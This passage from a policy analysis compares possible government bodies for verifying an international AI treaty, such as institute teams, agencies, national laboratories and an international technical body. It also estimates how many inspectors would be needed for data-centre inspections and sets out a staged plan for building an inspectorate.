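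Tierney's objection would also apply most strongly to a department like this, because Congress would have created it to enforce a ban, and its head would find it awkward to tell the President that a ban could not be verified. The department would probably face political opposition too. Cappelletti gives the bill little chance of passing a Republican Congress, and in the same week President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Kennedy filled ACDA's top posts with Republicans so that the agency would not belong to one party. A department founded by one wing of the Democratic Party would need similar protection.

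None of these proposals puts the technical work in the foreign ministry. The State Department could start quickly because its Bureau of Emerging Threats already covers hostile uses of AI, and researchers there would be close to the negotiators. But State has struggled to keep technical specialists even for nuclear weapons, a subject it has handled for decades. If the researchers worked elsewhere, a small liaison office at State would still give negotiators most of the benefit of having them close by.

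A 2025 U.S. Senate bill, S. 2938, comes closest to a national laboratory design. It would create an AI evaluation programme in the Energy Department within 90 days of becoming law. According to a summary by Congress Docket, developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request for testing, some of it classified. A company that refused would pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would test systems that companies want to release in the United States, so it would not verify what another government was doing.

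The Energy Department's laboratories would still suit verification research. They have secure computers, staff with clearances and long experience of protecting secrets from foreign visitors. They can also pay scientists through contractors and offer them other work when talks stall. But a laboratory that developed military AI could have an interest in opposing limits on it, just as the laboratories' directors argued against a nuclear test ban that would have stopped their own work. Chinese engineers might also be slow to trust a device from an American weapons laboratory, even if they were allowed to take it apart.

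### A national office with an international partner

Scher and colleagues propose the most complete plan for international verification. Their draft treaty sets up a Coalition Technical Body, whose Director-General would serve four years and could be reappointed once. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would appoint the Director-General and could veto the body's decisions. In an emergency, the Director-General could change the limit on training immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This would let the rules change with the technology without giving an international official final authority over them.

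Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to find every cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, and bring it under monitoring. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each country would also need a domestic agency to keep in touch with AI researchers, punish forbidden research and receive reports of accidental discoveries. The draft does not specify whether the same agency would find the chips and collect the declarations. It probably should, since companies would otherwise deal with two offices about the same data centre.

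Inspectors would stay at declared sites continuously, at least until better devices existed. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve any medium-sized training run in writing before it began. The United States and China would also verify compliance independently, using everything the Technical Body learned. This would duplicate some work, but both governments would probably insist on it, since neither would rely entirely on an international official for something this important.

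The weakest part is the challenge inspection of suspected sites. The inspected country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and could receive up to 20 visits a year. But the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus. Since the United States and China would both sit on the council, either could block an inspection of its own territory. This is a serious gap, because a secret data centre is the most obvious way to cheat.

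*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar pairing but would build it more gradually. An international agency would grow out of the existing network of AI institutes. The institutes would start by running model tests together, then develop safeguards, monitor compliance with them and eventually try out inspections of data centres. Countries would have a reason to join because only those with certified regulation could import the most advanced chips. That incentive has since weakened because China now wants to rely on its own chips.

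### Scoring the designs

The table scores each design on the six jobs of verification and on four conditions that decided how well earlier agencies worked. The scores are judgements and assume that each body would get roughly the powers its supporters propose.

| | Team in an AI institute | Foreign-ministry bureau | Independent agency or department | National laboratory | National office with international body |
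|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good | Poor | Fair | Good | Good |
| Supporting negotiators | Fair | Good | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Inspecting abroad | Poor | Poor | Fair | Poor | Good |
| Hosting inspectors | Poor | Poor | Fair | Fair | Good |
| Carrying out the treaty at home | Poor | Poor | Good | Poor | Good |
| Judging compliance | Poor | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair |
| Access to the head of government | Fair | Fair | Good | Poor | Fair |
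| Technical pay and careers | Good | Poor | Fair | Good | Fair |
| Legal power over firms | Poor | Poor | Good | Fair | Good |
| Protection from abolition | Fair | Poor | Fair | Good | Good while the treaty lasts |

A government does not need every job done at once, so adding up the columns would be a mistake. In late 2026 it needs research and some support for negotiators, which favours an AI institute or a laboratory. The pairing with an international body looks best overall, but it is the only design that requires a treaty.

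No design scores well on judging compliance. An office that writes the rules for companies, or builds the devices, has an interest in reporting that those rules or devices work. A small, separate office that can see all the evidence should judge compliance instead. The government can create that office when it has declarations to judge.

An independent agency scores low on protection from abolition, even though closing one takes an act of Congress, because having a single controversial subject makes it a visible target. ACDA's enemies could demand its closure in exchange for something else. A laboratory is safer because it does many other things. A team inside an institute would survive as long as the institute did, though a director could quietly move its staff to other work.

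### How many inspectors?

A rough formula gives the size of an inspectorate:

inspectors = sites × visits a year × team size × days per visit ÷ working days per inspector

Suppose that a treaty covers 200 data centres and that each gets four visits a year from a team of six. Each visit takes ten days of an inspector's time, including travel and reports. An inspector has 150 days a year for visits after leave, training and other duties. The answer is 200 × 4 × 6 × 10 ÷ 150, or 320 inspectors. All of these inputs are illustrative, and the result changes a great deal when they do:

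| Case | Sites | Visits a year | Team size | Days per visit | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 200 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 320 |
| Fewer sites | 50 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 80 |
| Monthly visits | 200 | 12 | 6 | 10 | 960 |
| Trips like those under the INF Treaty | 200 | 4 | 10 | 14 | 747 |
| Two people at each site every day | 200 | 1 | 2 | 365 | 973 |
| Short visits to check installed devices | 200 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 53 |

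The formula fits the one case with good figures. In the first year of the INF Treaty, American teams of ten made 244 inspections, and a short-notice visit took about 14 days of each inspector's time. If each inspector worked 150 days a year, that would require 228 inspectors. The On-Site Inspection Agency had identified 200 before it started, and its staff worked very long hours.

The IAEA has far fewer inspectors relative to its number of visits than the starting example. It carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in 2025 and, by an older count, has about 275 core field inspectors. That is roughly 11 visits per inspector, compared with 2.5 in the example. At the IAEA's rate, 800 visits a year would take about 75 inspectors instead of 320. But the IAEA has cameras, seals and decades of records on the more than 700 facilities it monitors, while the first AI inspectors would have very little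 of this. The OPCW may be a better guide. It has about 100 inspectors and planned 210 industry inspections for 2026, or about two per inspector, though its inspectors also do other work.

Stationing inspectors permanently is expensive. Scher and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. The same arrangement at 200 data centres would take 400 people, or 973 with cover for weekends and holidays. Since their draft relies on continuous presence at first, it would need either a very large inspectorate or far fewer sites. They would let the Technical Body order countries to concentrate their chips in fewer places, which might save more money than any new device.

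The number of sites is also the hardest input to estimate, because it depends on the cluster size at which the treaty applies. A treaty that covered only clusters of 10,000 chips or more would involve far fewer sites than one that covered clusters of 16 or more.

Only about one in three people in the IAEA's safeguards department is a field inspector. At that ratio, an agency with 320 inspectors would have about 1,000 staff, more than the On-Site Inspection Agency had in 1996. It would also need people to escort foreign inspectors at home, which took more staff than inspecting did under the INF Treaty. Even the largest version of CAISI that the Federation of American Scientists proposes, with 150 technical staff, would be much too small. But some of the inspectors could be technicians who have built data centres, rather than AI researchers. They could count chips and check seals, and there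 are many more of them.

### From research team to inspectorate

A government can reduce the risk of building the body too early by tying its growth to events. The plan below has five stages, and some steps have stronger historical support than others.

| Stage | What triggers it | Early sign of failure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A research team of 10 to 20 in an AI institute | A budget decision | After a year, it has published no successful attack on a device | Precedent for starting early; the size is inference |
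| 2. Mock inspections at home | A method survives hostile testing, or a company offers a data centre | Companies refuse, or negotiators ask no questions | Precedent |
| 3. Joint experiments with the other side | Both governments name technical counterparts | One side sends only diplomats, or hides how its devices work | Precedent from nuclear testing; inference that AI secrets would be safe |
| 4. A national office with legal powers | Formal talks on a binding limit begin | Companies cannot tell whether the law covers them | Precedent |
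| 5. An inspectorate and a separate compliance office | Negotiators agree on inspection rights | Many posts are still empty a month before the treaty takes effect | Precedent for the timing; inference that civilians can do it |

The first-stage team could start in Britain, the United States or both. It should include at least one person who has taken part in real inspections, because AI engineers may not know how an uncooperative host behaves. If the team goes a year without a successful attack, it is probably not looking hard enough, because early devices nearly always have flaws.

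Belfield leaves trial inspections until the last phase of his plan. Britain's mock inspections before the Chemical Weapons Convention suggest holding them much earlier, while the results can still influence the treaty's text. A short trial could show a data centre's managers that an ordinary wall display gives away a customer's name, just as the warhead test revealed secrets in empty shipping containers. tomsmilton suggests using the data centres in Britain's AI Growth Zones, areas set aside for AI development, and publicly funded computers such as Isambard. Publicly funded machines are probably the best place to start because no company would have to risk its model.

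Dodge and Hochberg's warning deserves the most attention during joint experiments. Engineers could begin by testing sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, on old hardware running a model that anyone can download, so that neither side would have much to steal. Scher and colleagues include early verification research in the first stage of their plan and have the two countries test chip monitoring in the third, during negotiations. They present the plan as one possible path and do not recommend it.

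The fourth stage should start before anyone signs a treaty. Australia passed its chemical weapons law before ratifying the convention and was ready on time, while the United States legislated afterwards and was about three years late with its industrial declarations. The law should name a lead department, set deadlines, and let the office require declarations from landlords and cloud companies as well as AI developers. The recommendation on declarations is an inference, since no earlier treaty covered buildings where several companies keep secrets from each other.

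The agency should start hiring inspectors four to six months before the treaty takes effect, as GAO recommended after the INF Treaty, and it needs funding before ratification. It is uncertain whether civilians can do the job as well as soldiers. A civilian service would be better suited to inspecting privately owned data centres, but it would have no aircraft or reserve of linguists, and AI companies would keep trying to hire its best people. The armed forces could lend it transport and linguists, as they once did for other departments.

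If the later stages are never triggered, the government would still have a small team that could help enforce export controls or check that customers are getting the AI model they paid for. The Federation of American Scientists wants CAISI's larger successor to be authorised for five years, with a GAO review in the third year. A verification team could follow the same timetable, and the reviewers could ask which methods had withstood attack and whether any negotiator had used the results.

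Events could also move much faster than the plan. After a serious AI accident, two presidents might agree to a limit within weeks and want inspectors in data centres by the summer. The first inspectors would probably come from the research team, the companies and the people who ran the mock inspections. A government could find money and aircraft for them quickly, as the Pentagon did in 1988, but it could not train experienced team chiefs in a few weeks.
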